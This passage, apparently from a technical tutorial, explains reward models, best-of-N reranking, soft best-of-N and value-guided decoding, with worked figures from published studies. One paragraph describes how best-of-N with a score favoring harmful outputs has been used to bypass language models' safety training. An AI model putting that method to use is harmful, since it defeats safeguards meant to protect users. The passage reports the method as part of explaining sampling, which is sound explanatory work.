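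Training the body lets it develop new features but takes much more memory and computing time. Ziegler and colleagues trained the whole network with a small learning rate of 1.77 × 10⁻⁵. To avoid overfitting, they made only one pass over the data, or 625 updates for 5,000 style choices in batches of eight. A single pass then became standard advice, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues found in *RewardBench 2* (2025) that more than one can help. Developers can choose the number of passes for their own data by measuring the loss on held-out choices after each pass and stopping when it begins to rise.

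### TuneJury, a small scorer

*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer for computer-generated music that a small project could copy. Its body is three frozen encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. Two encode the audio clip, one as 512 numbers and the other as 1,024, and the third encodes the text prompt as another 512. A head with four hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 units reduces these 2,048 numbers to one score.

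The head has 2,791,169 trainable parameters, according to TuneJury's project page, and three quarters of them are in its first layer. Kim and colleagues trained it on 17,554 pairs from four public collections, using the Bradley–Terry loss. With about 159 parameters per pair, overfitting is a risk. They stopped training when the loss on separate validation pairs no longer improved. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), which uses the same scorer, reports that the head has dropout of 0.5, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. Because the encoders' outputs were computed in advance, a full run took minutes on one mid-range graphics card.

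The same design would work for text, with a frozen language model in place of the encoders. TuneJury's 17,554 pairs are still far more than one person can label, and its encoders had already learned about music from large collections of audio.

TuneJury's scorer may rate everything from an unfamiliar music generator too high or too low. Kim and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to each system's scores, which they estimate from a few human comparisons. On one set of comparisons from early 2026, using 10 for this correction matched the accuracy of retraining on 250, though the result varied with the set. A project that reranks candidates from a single base model doesn't need this correction, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. It would need the correction if it pooled candidates from two models.

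### Choices that don't fit the model

Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing one candidate over another don't depend on which other candidates are shown. In the example, the first note is 2.72 times as likely to be chosen as the second, both in the set of four and when only those two are shown. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it fails when candidates are near-duplicates.

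Suppose someone adds an exact copy of the first note to the set of four. Luce's rule now gives each copy a 32.4% chance, so the chance that the labeler picks that text rises from 48% to 65%. But a real labeler wouldn't like the text more because it appears twice, so they would still pick it 48% of the time, or about 24% for each copy. The rule overestimates the chance because it assumes that a labeler misjudges each candidate independently, but a labeler who overrates one copy will overrate the other too.

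Training on such choices lowers the copied text's score by ln 2, or 0.69, from 1.2 to 0.51, because the network has to fit each copy's win rate of only 24%. The new score is about the same as the fourth note's 0.5, although readers pick the text twice as often as the fourth note. A base model's most common responses are the most likely to appear beside a near-copy, so the error favors unusual text. Removing near-duplicates before labeling prevents this error. Pairwise choices also avoid it, because a pair of copies only produces an uninformative label.

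Giving each note a single score also assumes that the majority's preferences don't form a cycle, but they can even when each labeler is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank three notes as ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three notes the same score and predicts that each note has a 50% chance of winning any pairing.

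Even without cycles, the model treats disagreement as noise around one shared value. If 70% of people want a detailed answer and 30% want a short one, the detailed answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher. The gap would be the same if everyone weakly preferred detail and chose it 70% of the time. Best-of-N makes this worse for the minority because it picks the higher-scoring detailed answer every time, rather than 70% of the time.

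Labelers who always prefer A to B also cause a problem, because a larger gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, so training keeps widening it. TuneJury's scores mostly lie between −2 and 2, but the largest gaps reach about 10 on pairs that the team built from clips with clearly different expert ratings. A gap of 10 predicts that people will choose the lower-scored clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, and no project has enough data to distinguish that rate from the one predicted by a gap of 8.

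Ties fit easily into the loss for pairs. Kim and colleagues gave a tie a target of 0.5, halfway between a win and a loss, which pulls the two scores together. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, trained a GPT-2 reward model on his own ratings of folk tunes, using OpenAI's code, which had no field for ties. As he describes in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he entered each tie as two choices, one for each side. This also pulls the scores together, but it gives a tie twice the weight of a clear preference. Kim and colleagues dropped pairs judged "both bad", because a score that only measures differences can't show that both responses are bad.

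### Does the network learn a scale or memorize pairs?

Branwen doubts that networks trained this way learn a Bradley–Terry scale at all. Each response usually appears in only one comparison, so nothing links the pairs into a common ranking. A network could lower its loss by finding an accidental feature that separates the winner from the loser within each pair. The resulting ranking might be inconsistent, with A above B, B above C and C above A, and it might not help rank new responses at all.

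Branwen's evidence comes from image generators that train against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell real pictures from generated ones. The discriminator of one generator, BigGAN, was highly accurate on its training data but did no better than random guessing on real images it hadn't trained on. When Branwen used another discriminator's output as a quality score to rank real anime faces, he found odd results at both the top and the bottom. He concluded that discriminators memorize their training data, and that reward models might do the same. He proposes first fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the choices to estimate a quality score for each response, then training the network to predict that score.

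Part of the objection fails because Ziegler and colleagues' reward model gives each response a single number, so its rankings can't form a cycle. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Only a network that reads two responses together and outputs a winner could produce cycles. Branwen himself grants elsewhere in the essay that a network able to predict a person's choice for every possible pair must have learned something equivalent to a quality rating.

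Sun and colleagues offer the best theoretical answer to whether the scores are meaningful for new responses. Estimating a separate score for each of N responses takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 1,000 responses that is several thousand, but putting each response in one pair gives only 500. A reward model, however, computes scores from features of the text, so it can score a response that was never compared, much as a sports analyst can rate a new team from its players and budget before its first match. They prove that a network trained on fixed text features converges on the true choice probabilities as the number of comparisons grows, if the true scores vary smoothly with the features and training comes close enough to the best possible fit.

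This shows that a network can in principle learn from disconnected pairs, but the guarantee is of little use to a small project because the guaranteed rate of learning falls sharply as the number of features grows. With 768 features and moderate smoothness, a thousand times more comparisons would shrink the main term of the error bound by about 2%, and the growth of a logarithmic factor would more than cancel that reduction. Real networks learn much faster than the bound guarantees, presumably because only a few of the features matter for any one preference.

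Branwen's remedy also changes less than it seems to when every response appears in only one pair. A Bradley–Terry fit with the same prior for every response then gives all the winners one score and all the losers another, because the data don't otherwise distinguish them. A network trained to predict those scores is in effect trained to separate winners from losers. Sun and colleagues proposed nearly the same method, with an ordinary classifier in place of the Bradley–Terry loss, and found that it worked well in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. A project needs overlapping comparisons or additional information about each response to gain more from Branwen's remedy. For the additional information, he suggests the network's own predictions and the training round that produced the response.

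A network must be tested on new pairs to tell whether it has only memorized its training data. If it has, it will get about half of them right. Kim and colleagues retrained TuneJury four times, each time leaving out one of the four collections and then testing it on that one. It correctly predicted 62.5% to 81.5% of the choices in the three larger collections, so it had learned something general about what listeners prefer. When a network trains on each pair only once, the loss on each batch before the update gives a similar check without a separate test, because the network has not yet seen those choices.

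### Accuracy and calibration

Held-out accuracy is the share of new choices that the scorer predicts correctly. All the candidates for one prompt should go on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the test will contain texts that the network was trained on. TuneJury was right on 70.9% of 2,035 held-out pairs. People would not do much better. On a separate benchmark of 1,340 pairs, TuneJury agreed with 71.9% of the recorded votes. Two members of the team judged 30 of those pairs and agreed with the votes on 19 and 21 of them.

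If a scorer is well calibrated, candidates it gives a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. Kim and colleagues sorted the test pairs into ten equal groups by the gap between their two scores, and found an average difference of 3.4 percentage points between predicted and actual results. TuneJury did no better than guessing when the gap was below 0.13, and was right about 97% of the time when the gap was above 2.64. A reranking system could therefore treat the top two candidates as tied when their scores are close and, for example, return the shorter one.

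Testing the scorer with parts of its input removed can also show whether it uses them. Removing the prompt changed TuneJury's choice on only 169 of the 2,035 pairs, and the version with the prompt was right on 89 of those, against 80 for the version without it. Its scores depended mainly on how good the music sounded and little on whether it matched the user's request. A text scorer with the same fault would give a high score to a polite note that left out what the user had asked for.

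A scoring network that is accurate on one kind of material may not be accurate on another. In one outside test, TuneJury ranked four music generators in the same order as human listeners did, but it ranked real music third of the five sources, while the listeners ranked it first. Most of its training pairs contained only generated music.

### From test accuracy to better reranking

The scorer's accuracy on pairs can be used to estimate how much better its picks are than random ones. If true quality and the score both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, the scorer ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and the highest-scoring of four candidates is on average 1.03 × ρ standard deviations better than a random one.

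| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Average gain from best-of-4, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the gain, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds less than a fifth. Accuracy here means agreement with true quality, so a scorer that matches 70% of noisy human picks may be better than the 70% row implies. The calculation also assumes that the score is equally reliable for all candidates, which tends to be false for the extreme ones that appear when N is large.

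In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that a scorer used for reranking should be judged by its pairwise error. Earlier theory used the squared difference between the learned score and a true one. Doubling every score changes that difference but not the candidate that best-of-N returns. Sriraman and Block also doubt that a true numerical score exists when people only make comparisons. They prove that if pairwise error is small on the base model's ordinary responses, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate. If N is too large, best-of-N can still pick responses that the scorer overrates.

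Experiments generally show that reward models with better test results are better at reranking, though most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues test reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most of the prompts are previously unpublished and come from people's conversations with AI systems. In five of the areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on the benchmark and the quality of their best-of-N picks. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, found the same pattern for code and mathematics with responses from one 13-billion-parameter model.

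The sixth area tests for arbitrary preferences between equally good answers. If a model is asked to name a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both correct, so a good scorer should give them similar scores, well above any wrong answer. A scorer that always scores "red" higher would remove variety from the base model's answers without improving them.

### What small open reward models achieve

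Anyone can download a reward model that already works fairly well. These are the RewardBench 2 results, in percent, for four small ones from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, as Malik and colleagues list them:

| Underlying model | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 74.7 | 76.2 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
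| Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.5 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |

The last of these had the highest average in the paper's table, ahead of much larger general models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. These results are from 2025 and don't show the current ranking. All four models were weakest at checking precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u". An ordinary program can check many such rules exactly, so a reranking system can discard candidates that break them before scoring the rest.

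A reward model with a good average on a public benchmark may still do poorly on a particular base model's text. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measured how reliably reward models scored correct answers above incorrect ones, where guessing scores 0.5. A small reward model, InternLM2 with 1.8 billion parameters, reached 0.581 on answers written by Gemma 2 9B but only 0.504 on answers by Claude 3 Haiku. Public benchmarks also can't measure one person's taste. Before training anything, a small project can run a downloaded reward model on a few hundred of its own labeled comparisons. If the model already predicts most of the choices, the project may need only a new head on a frozen body, or no training.

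## Sampling several complete responses and keeping the best-scored one

An operator can put a scoring network to use as soon as it predicts people's choices reasonably well, because best-of-N needs only that network and the base model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N candidates from the base model, independently and at the same temperature.
2. Compute a score for each candidate together with the prompt.
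3. Return the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

The only setting is N, the number of responses sampled. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores, but it also gives the system more chances to pick a response that the network overrates, so quality can fall while the score rises.

### What comes out

Suppose a base model can answer some prompt in only three ways. It gives a poor answer 30% of the time, a fair one 60% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the scoring network ranks them correctly. Best-of-4 returns the poor answer only if all four draws are poor, which has a chance of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. It returns the good answer if at least one draw is good, which has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. It returns the fair answer the remaining 64.8% of the time.

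Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, from which these three probabilities come, give the general rule for responses that all have different scores:

P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ.

F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that all N draws score no higher than y, and the second removes the cases in which all N score strictly lower.

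Let F(y) be the probability that a response from the base model scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. Any particular paragraph is so improbable that the two are almost equal. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) treats the scores as continuous, in which case best-of-N multiplies the base model's probability of each response by N × F(y)ᴺ⁻¹. The response with the highest possible score becomes N times as likely. A response at the median becomes half as likely with N = 4 and 1/2,048 as likely with N = 16.

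F(y) is the response's percentile among everything the base model might write. The first three results in this table therefore hold for any prompt and any scoring network, provided the scores are continuous:

| N | Chance of a response from the top tenth | Chance of outscoring a single draw | KL divergence from the base model, in nats | Average gain in score, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
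| 2 | 19% | 67% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 34% | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 81% | 94% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |

The best-scored of N responses has an N/(N + 1) chance of outscoring one more response drawn from the base model. Each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, and best-of-N chooses from N of them. Beirami and colleagues prove that this probability is an upper bound when responses can repeat or tie.

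If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gain from each extra candidate shrinks quickly. Going from one candidate to four raises the average score of the kept response by 1.03 standard deviations, or about 0.34 per extra candidate. The next 12 candidates add 0.74, and the 48 after that add 0.58, or about 0.012 each.

All these figures measure success by the network's own scores. By that measure, the best of 64 answers beats a single answer 98.5% of the time. In the comparison described earlier, people preferred Nakano and colleagues' best-of-64 answers only 68% of the time. The difference comes from noise in people's judgements and errors in the reward model.

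### When the KL formula is exact

The KL divergences in the table come from the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N. If scores are continuous, a response's score percentile u, expressed as a fraction, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base model. Best-of-N multiplies this density by N × uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, ln N + (N − 1) × ln u, under the best-of-N distribution. There, ln u averages −1/N, which gives the formula.

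Many papers, starting with Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, treated the formula as exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, because a language model's responses are discrete. The error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For the 24-token response described earlier, whose most probable version came up once in 210,000 draws, the formula is off by no more than 0.04 nats even at N = 64.

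For short answers, the formula can give a value that is far too high. With the three answers above, the true divergence at N = 64 is 2.29 nats, not 3.17. It can never exceed ln 10, or 2.30, because at most the system returns the good answer every time. For a question with two equally likely answers, the limit is ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. Beirami and colleagues saw the same effect in a real model, Gemma 9B. On prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already far from the true value at N of about 20.

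The formula overestimates how far the output has moved from the base model, so the error is a safe one. For short answers, a better estimate uses ε, the base model's probability of the response that best-of-N returned. The average of ln[(1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ)/ε] over many returned responses is also an upper bound on the divergence, so the operator can compute both bounds and use the smaller.

### The best possible trade

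Best-of-N raises the score and moves the output away from the base model. To judge whether it does this efficiently, one needs to know the highest average score that any method could reach at the same distance. The usual way to state the problem is to look for the distribution q that maximizes

(average score under q) − β × KL(q‖p),

where p is the base model's distribution and β sets the price of each nat of divergence.

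The solution takes one rearrangement. Define a new distribution

p*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β × ln(p*(y)/p(y)) + β × ln Z. Substituting this for the score turns the whole objective into

β × ln Z − β × KL(q‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when q = p*, the tilted distribution. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if the divergence is capped instead of penalized, the unique solution has the same form, with β set so that the divergence equals the cap.

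The tilt multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β) for every point of score, which is 2.7 when β = 1 and 7.4 when β = 0.5, so a smaller β steers more strongly. Some papers, including *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, use exp(β × score) instead, so a larger β steers more strongly in those papers.

If the poor, fair and good answers score −1, 0 and 1, the tilted distribution with β = 1 returns them 11%, 61% and 28% of the time. Best-of-4 returned the good answer a little more often and almost never returned the poor one. The tilted distribution returns the poor answer more often because it only adjusts each answer's probability according to its score, whereas best-of-4 returns a poor answer only when all four samples are poor.

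### Drawing from the candidates instead of taking the top one

No program can sample from the tilted distribution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) approximates it by changing only the last step of best-of-N. The program still draws and scores N candidates, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/β).

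The four new notes about the barking dog had scores of 1.3, 0.4, −1.1 and 1.6. Soft best-of-N would return them with these probabilities:

| Note | Score | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite, mentions 2 a.m., asks to talk | 1.3 | 29% | 35% | 23% |
| Polite, never mentions the dog | 0.4 | 23% | 14% | 1% |
| Threatens to call the police | −1.1 | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Three times as long | 1.6 | 31% | 47% | 76% |

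The procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N as β approaches zero. As β grows, it picks among the candidates more evenly and approaches sampling from the base model alone.

If β = 1 and the operator hasn't rescaled the scores, the formula is identical to Luce's choice rule, on which the network was trained. The system then returns each candidate as often as the network predicts that people would choose it. If 30% of people prefer a short answer and the rest prefer a detailed one, it returns the short one 30% of the time instead of never. But it also sometimes returns a bad candidate with a low score, like the threatening note in 3% of cases.

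With β fixed, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence between the two is at most ln(1 + V/N), where V is the variance of exp(score/β) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, V equals exp(1/β²) − 1, and the tilt raises the average score by 1/β. A gain of one standard deviation therefore requires β = 1, and 16 candidates are enough to keep the divergence to at most about 0.1 nats. The same bound requires about 500 candidates for a gain of two standard deviations and about 75,000 for three. The paper also proves that, in general, the divergence cannot shrink faster than 1/N.

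Soft best-of-N also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, whereas it does not change which response ordinary best-of-N picks. Anyone who replaces the scoring network therefore has to choose β again.

### How close ordinary best-of-N comes

When scores are normally distributed, the tilted distribution raises the average score by √(2 × KL) standard deviations, the most possible at a given KL divergence. This maximum is 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 standard deviations at the divergences of best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64. Best-of-N itself raises the average by 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34, which is 91% to 93% of the maximum.

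Best-of-N comes even closer to the optimum if the aim is to beat the base model's response as often as possible. Gui and colleagues derived the distribution with the highest win rate at each divergence, which tilts the base model's distribution by each response's score percentile instead of the score itself. The largest difference they found was at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal distribution wins about 67.6%. They see a practical advantage in setting N instead of a KL penalty, because fine-tuning has to estimate its divergence from samples and training can exploit errors in that estimate, while best-of-N needs no estimate.

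Best-of-N closely matches the tilted distribution because its factor N × uᴺ⁻¹ equals N × exp((N − 1) × ln u). This makes best-of-N an exact tilted distribution for a different score, the logarithm of the percentile u, with β = 1/(N − 1). Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, among continuous scores, only those equal to a constant plus a positive multiple of ln u give an exact match with the tilt by the original score. Scores of this form have an upper limit, and the share of responses falling more than a given distance below it shrinks exponentially with that distance.

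For very long outputs, the two distributions become close under much broader conditions. Yang and colleagues proved this for an artificial model that draws each token independently, with a score that is the sum of the tokens' individual scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones, and showed that the divergence per token goes to zero. In both cases, N has to grow exponentially with the length of the text. To move 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens, the system would need about 22,000 candidates. These theorems help explain why best-of-N compares so well with more complicated methods, but in practice nobody samples that many candidates for a paragraph.

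A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a particular property of the text has stayed the same. Gui and colleagues compared fine-tuned models and found large differences in response length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect, so researchers who care about length need to measure it directly.

### What the base model never samples

Best-of-N only returns responses that the base model wrote. If the base model writes an acceptable response with probability p, the chance that at least one of N candidates is acceptable is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and even a perfect scoring network can't pick an acceptable response more often than that. With p = 1%, 64 candidates include an acceptable one 47% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 300 candidates. With p = 0.01%, it takes about 30,000.

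The table of KL divergences shows the same limit, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. To match the divergence that Ziegler and colleagues reached with reinforcement learning, best-of-N would need at least 1,100 candidates for the descriptive continuations (6 nats) and about 60,000 for the cheerful ones (10 nats). Reranking is suited to selecting the better responses from among the kinds a model already produces fairly often.

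If the base model rarely generates a good response, the remedy is to change what it generates, with a clearer prompt, a few examples or a different model. A higher temperature makes the candidates more varied, but usually makes the average one worse. Before labeling anything, a small team can read 50 candidates for each of a few prompts. If none of them is good enough to return, a scoring network won't help.

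Coverage also matters when someone selects for bad responses. Beirami and colleagues point out that people have used best-of-N with a score that favors harmful responses to bypass language models' safety training. An ordinary user will rarely see a harmful response that appears once in a thousand draws on average, but someone who draws a thousand times and keeps the worst response has a 63% chance of getting it.

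### Tokens and delay

Best-of-N requires the base model to generate N times as much text. If the notes about the dog average 150 tokens, a best-of-16 system generates 2,400 tokens and discards 2,250. The scoring network also has to process all 16 notes, each with its prompt. This takes much less compute than generating them, because a network can process a finished text in one pass and the scoring network can be small.

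*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research reranked responses from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Chai's app lets people chat with AI characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The smallest of the company's reward models based on GPT-2 had 124 million parameters, about 2% as many as GPT-J. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so scoring the candidates with this model took little computation compared with generating them.

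A single graphics card can often generate a few candidates at once in little more time than one takes, but with too many it slows down or runs out of memory. Even with unlimited hardware, the system has to wait for the longest candidate. The user also sees nothing until the system has scored every candidate, whereas an ordinary chatbot can display its response word by word.

Irvine and colleagues added artificial delays to measure their effect on conversation length. One extra second shortened the average conversation by 3.0%, and two seconds shortened it by 6.1%. Doubling N from 4 to 8 lengthened conversations by 6.9%. If the two effects add up, N = 8 would still lengthen conversations overall as long as it added less than about 2.3 seconds of delay. Doubling N also doubled the cost of generation, and the company kept N = 4.

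A system can reduce the average number of candidates it needs by drawing one at a time and stopping at the first whose score passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat and compare it with best-of-N. When the threshold accepts only the top tenth of scores, rewind-and-repeat takes 10 draws on average, outscores a single draw 95% of the time, and has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the base model. Best-of-N needs 19 draws to win as often, but its divergence is only 2.00 nats.

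The threshold has to suit the prompt, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt. With a fixed threshold, the program might accept the first candidate for one prompt and reject hundreds for another, so it also needs a maximum number of draws.

### Measured gains

In the early OpenAI projects, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N as a research tool, and Nakano and colleagues later made it part of their best system. In tests on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, people preferred that system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These comparisons measure the whole system, including GPT-3's fine-tuning on demonstrations and its access to the web. The 68% preference over the same model's single answers is a better measure of what reranking added.

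Irvine and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from a deployed product. They fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. They then randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without best-of-4 selection and counted the messages users sent per conversation. For the most promising reward models, they also followed at least 10,000 new users in each group for 30 days.

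Nobody at Chai compared candidates to train these reward models. The labels came from users' behavior. In one version, a response counted as good if the user continued the conversation after it. In another it counted as good if the user didn't ask for a replacement, and in a third it had to meet both conditions. The three networks gave quite different results over 30 days, relative to the chatbot without reranking:

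| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continued conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest rise in returning users. Best-of-N sampling increased what each network had learned to predict, but selecting for one kind of engagement was a poor way to increase another. None of these measures shows whether the responses were better for users. A response that keeps a lonely user talking late into the night would count as a success in all three versions. The study is strong evidence that a small network can shift users' behavior by choosing among four responses, but weak evidence about the quality of those responses.

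In the same study, ten times more training data lengthened conversations by a further 11.4 percentage points, while a reward model ten times larger added only 5.0. Networks based on GPT-2 did better than networks of similar size based on RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. Going from 4 candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by 13.6%, about twice the gain from going from 4 to 8. This is close to the ratio of 1.9 expected if scores are normally distributed. The paper has placeholders where some numbers should be, including the margin of error for 16 candidates, so the finer comparisons deserve some caution.

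One of Chai's reward models also worked on a language model the company hadn't built it for. Reranking alone lengthened conversations by 37%. Switching to Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned, lengthened them by 16%. Doing both lengthened them by 54%, almost the sum of the two. Both chatbots were based on GPT-J, so this doesn't show that a reward model will work on an unrelated language model.

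By 2026, according to Sriraman and Block, a learned reward model had become the standard way to choose among parallel samples when the answers can't be checked automatically. Some newer methods use best-of-N only as a starting point. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* applies one of them to pre-trained models, which often continue a question instead of answering it. Plain best-of-N is inefficient for these models because most of their independent samples are useless.

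The method starts with the best of four candidates. It cuts that response at a random point, keeps the first part and has the base model write a new ending. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower by an amount d, it still replaces the old one with probability exp(−d/β), so that the process targets the tilted distribution rather than the highest score. The program repeats these steps a set number of times. This lets it keep a good opening while trying different endings, whereas best-of-N has to sample a good opening and a good ending in the same response.

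This method raised the score of the pre-trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. The baseline was the same model's ordinary output, so the gain includes the effects of both the initial best-of-4 selection and the rewriting. On tasks with checkable answers, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 0.398 to 0.557. Neither model's weights changed, so the base models could already produce the better answers, though they seldom did so in a single sample.

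## Changing next-token probabilities with a value network

Best-of-N rejects a response only after the base model has finished it. If a note about the barking dog opens with a threat, the base model still generates the rest before the scoring network gives it a low score. A value network predicts the final score from an unfinished response, so the system can react at the first threatening word. Before drawing each token, the system raises the probability of tokens that tend to lead to high scores and lowers that of the others.

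### Deriving the rule for one token

The tilted distribution over whole responses is exactly equivalent to a rule for each token.

Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and let z be a possible next token. A response's weight is its base probability times exp(score/β). Under the tilted distribution, the probability that z comes next is the total weight of all responses that begin with s and then z, divided by the total weight of all responses that begin with s. The first total is p(s) × p(z | s) × E[exp(score/β) | s, z], where E averages over the ways in which the base model might finish the text. The second is p(s) × E[exp(score/β) | s]. The factor p(s) cancels, leaving

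p*(z | s) = p(z | s) × E[exp(score/β) | s, z] / E[exp(score/β) | s].

Now define the value of an unfinished text as

V(s) = β × ln E[exp(score/β) | s].

The denominator is the same for every z, so the rule becomes

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(V/β),

where V is the value of the text with the new token added. In practice, the program adds V/β to each token's logit and then computes the probabilities as usual. Multiplying the rule over all the tokens of a response gives back the tilted distribution, because the value after each token cancels against the denominator at the next one.

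Suppose there are only three possible next tokens:

| Token | Base probability | Value | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.412 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.317 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.271 |

With β = 1, the weights before normalization are 0.5, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.2 × e² = 1.478, which add up to 2.793, so the least likely token becomes the most likely. With β = 4, the tokens keep their original order, but their probabilities move closer together. Adding 10 to all three values would not change the probabilities, so it doesn't matter that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

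The KL divergence for this one token is 0.32 nats at β = 1 and 0.02 nats at β = 4. The divergence adds up across tokens, so 0.02 nats at each of 150 tokens gives about 3 nats for the whole response, close to the figure for best-of-64.

### Two definitions of value

Many methods, including Nikulkov's, replace the V in the derivation with a simpler value, the plain average of the final score over the base model's continuations. We call this average the "expected score" and V the "soft value". If half the continuations of some text score 0 and half score 2, the expected score is 1, while the soft value with β = 1 is ln((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43.

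The soft value is higher because the exponential gives more weight to high-scoring continuations. In this example, it falls to 1.12 at β = 4, close to the average. It rises to 1.83 at β = 0.25 and approaches 2, the highest score among the possible continuations, as β approaches zero. The choice of definition therefore matters more as steering gets stronger.

The soft value gives the best tradeoff between score and KL divergence for the whole response, while the expected score gives the best tradeoff for the next token alone, assuming the unsteered base model writes the rest. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove the result for the expected score and point out that their token-level problem is more restrictive than the whole-response problem.

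Suppose the base model is equally likely to write token A or token B. After A, the final score is always 1. After B, the score is 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on one more token. Both A and B have an expected score of 1, so steering by expected score leaves each at 50%. Their soft values are 1 and 1.43, so steering by soft value raises B to 61%. After B, both methods raise the probability of the token that scores 2 to 88%. The average score minus the KL divergence is 1.22 when steering by expected score and 1.24 when steering by soft value. The expected score undervalues B because it is calculated from the base model's even odds after B, while the steered model will usually write the token that scores 2.

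The gap grows when the good continuation is rare. If one continuation in 100 scores 5 and the rest score 0, the expected score is 0.05, while the soft value at β = 1 is 0.91. In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) consider this a basic limitation of the expected score, because an opening can get a low value if the base model seldom writes its best continuations. But the soft value is harder to estimate. If we sample 50 continuations, there is a 60% chance that none scores 5, and the estimate would then be 0.

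### Learning the value of unfinished text

Training a value network requires no human labels beyond those already used for the reward model. The base model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each response, and the value network learns to predict these scores from the unfinished responses, called prefixes.

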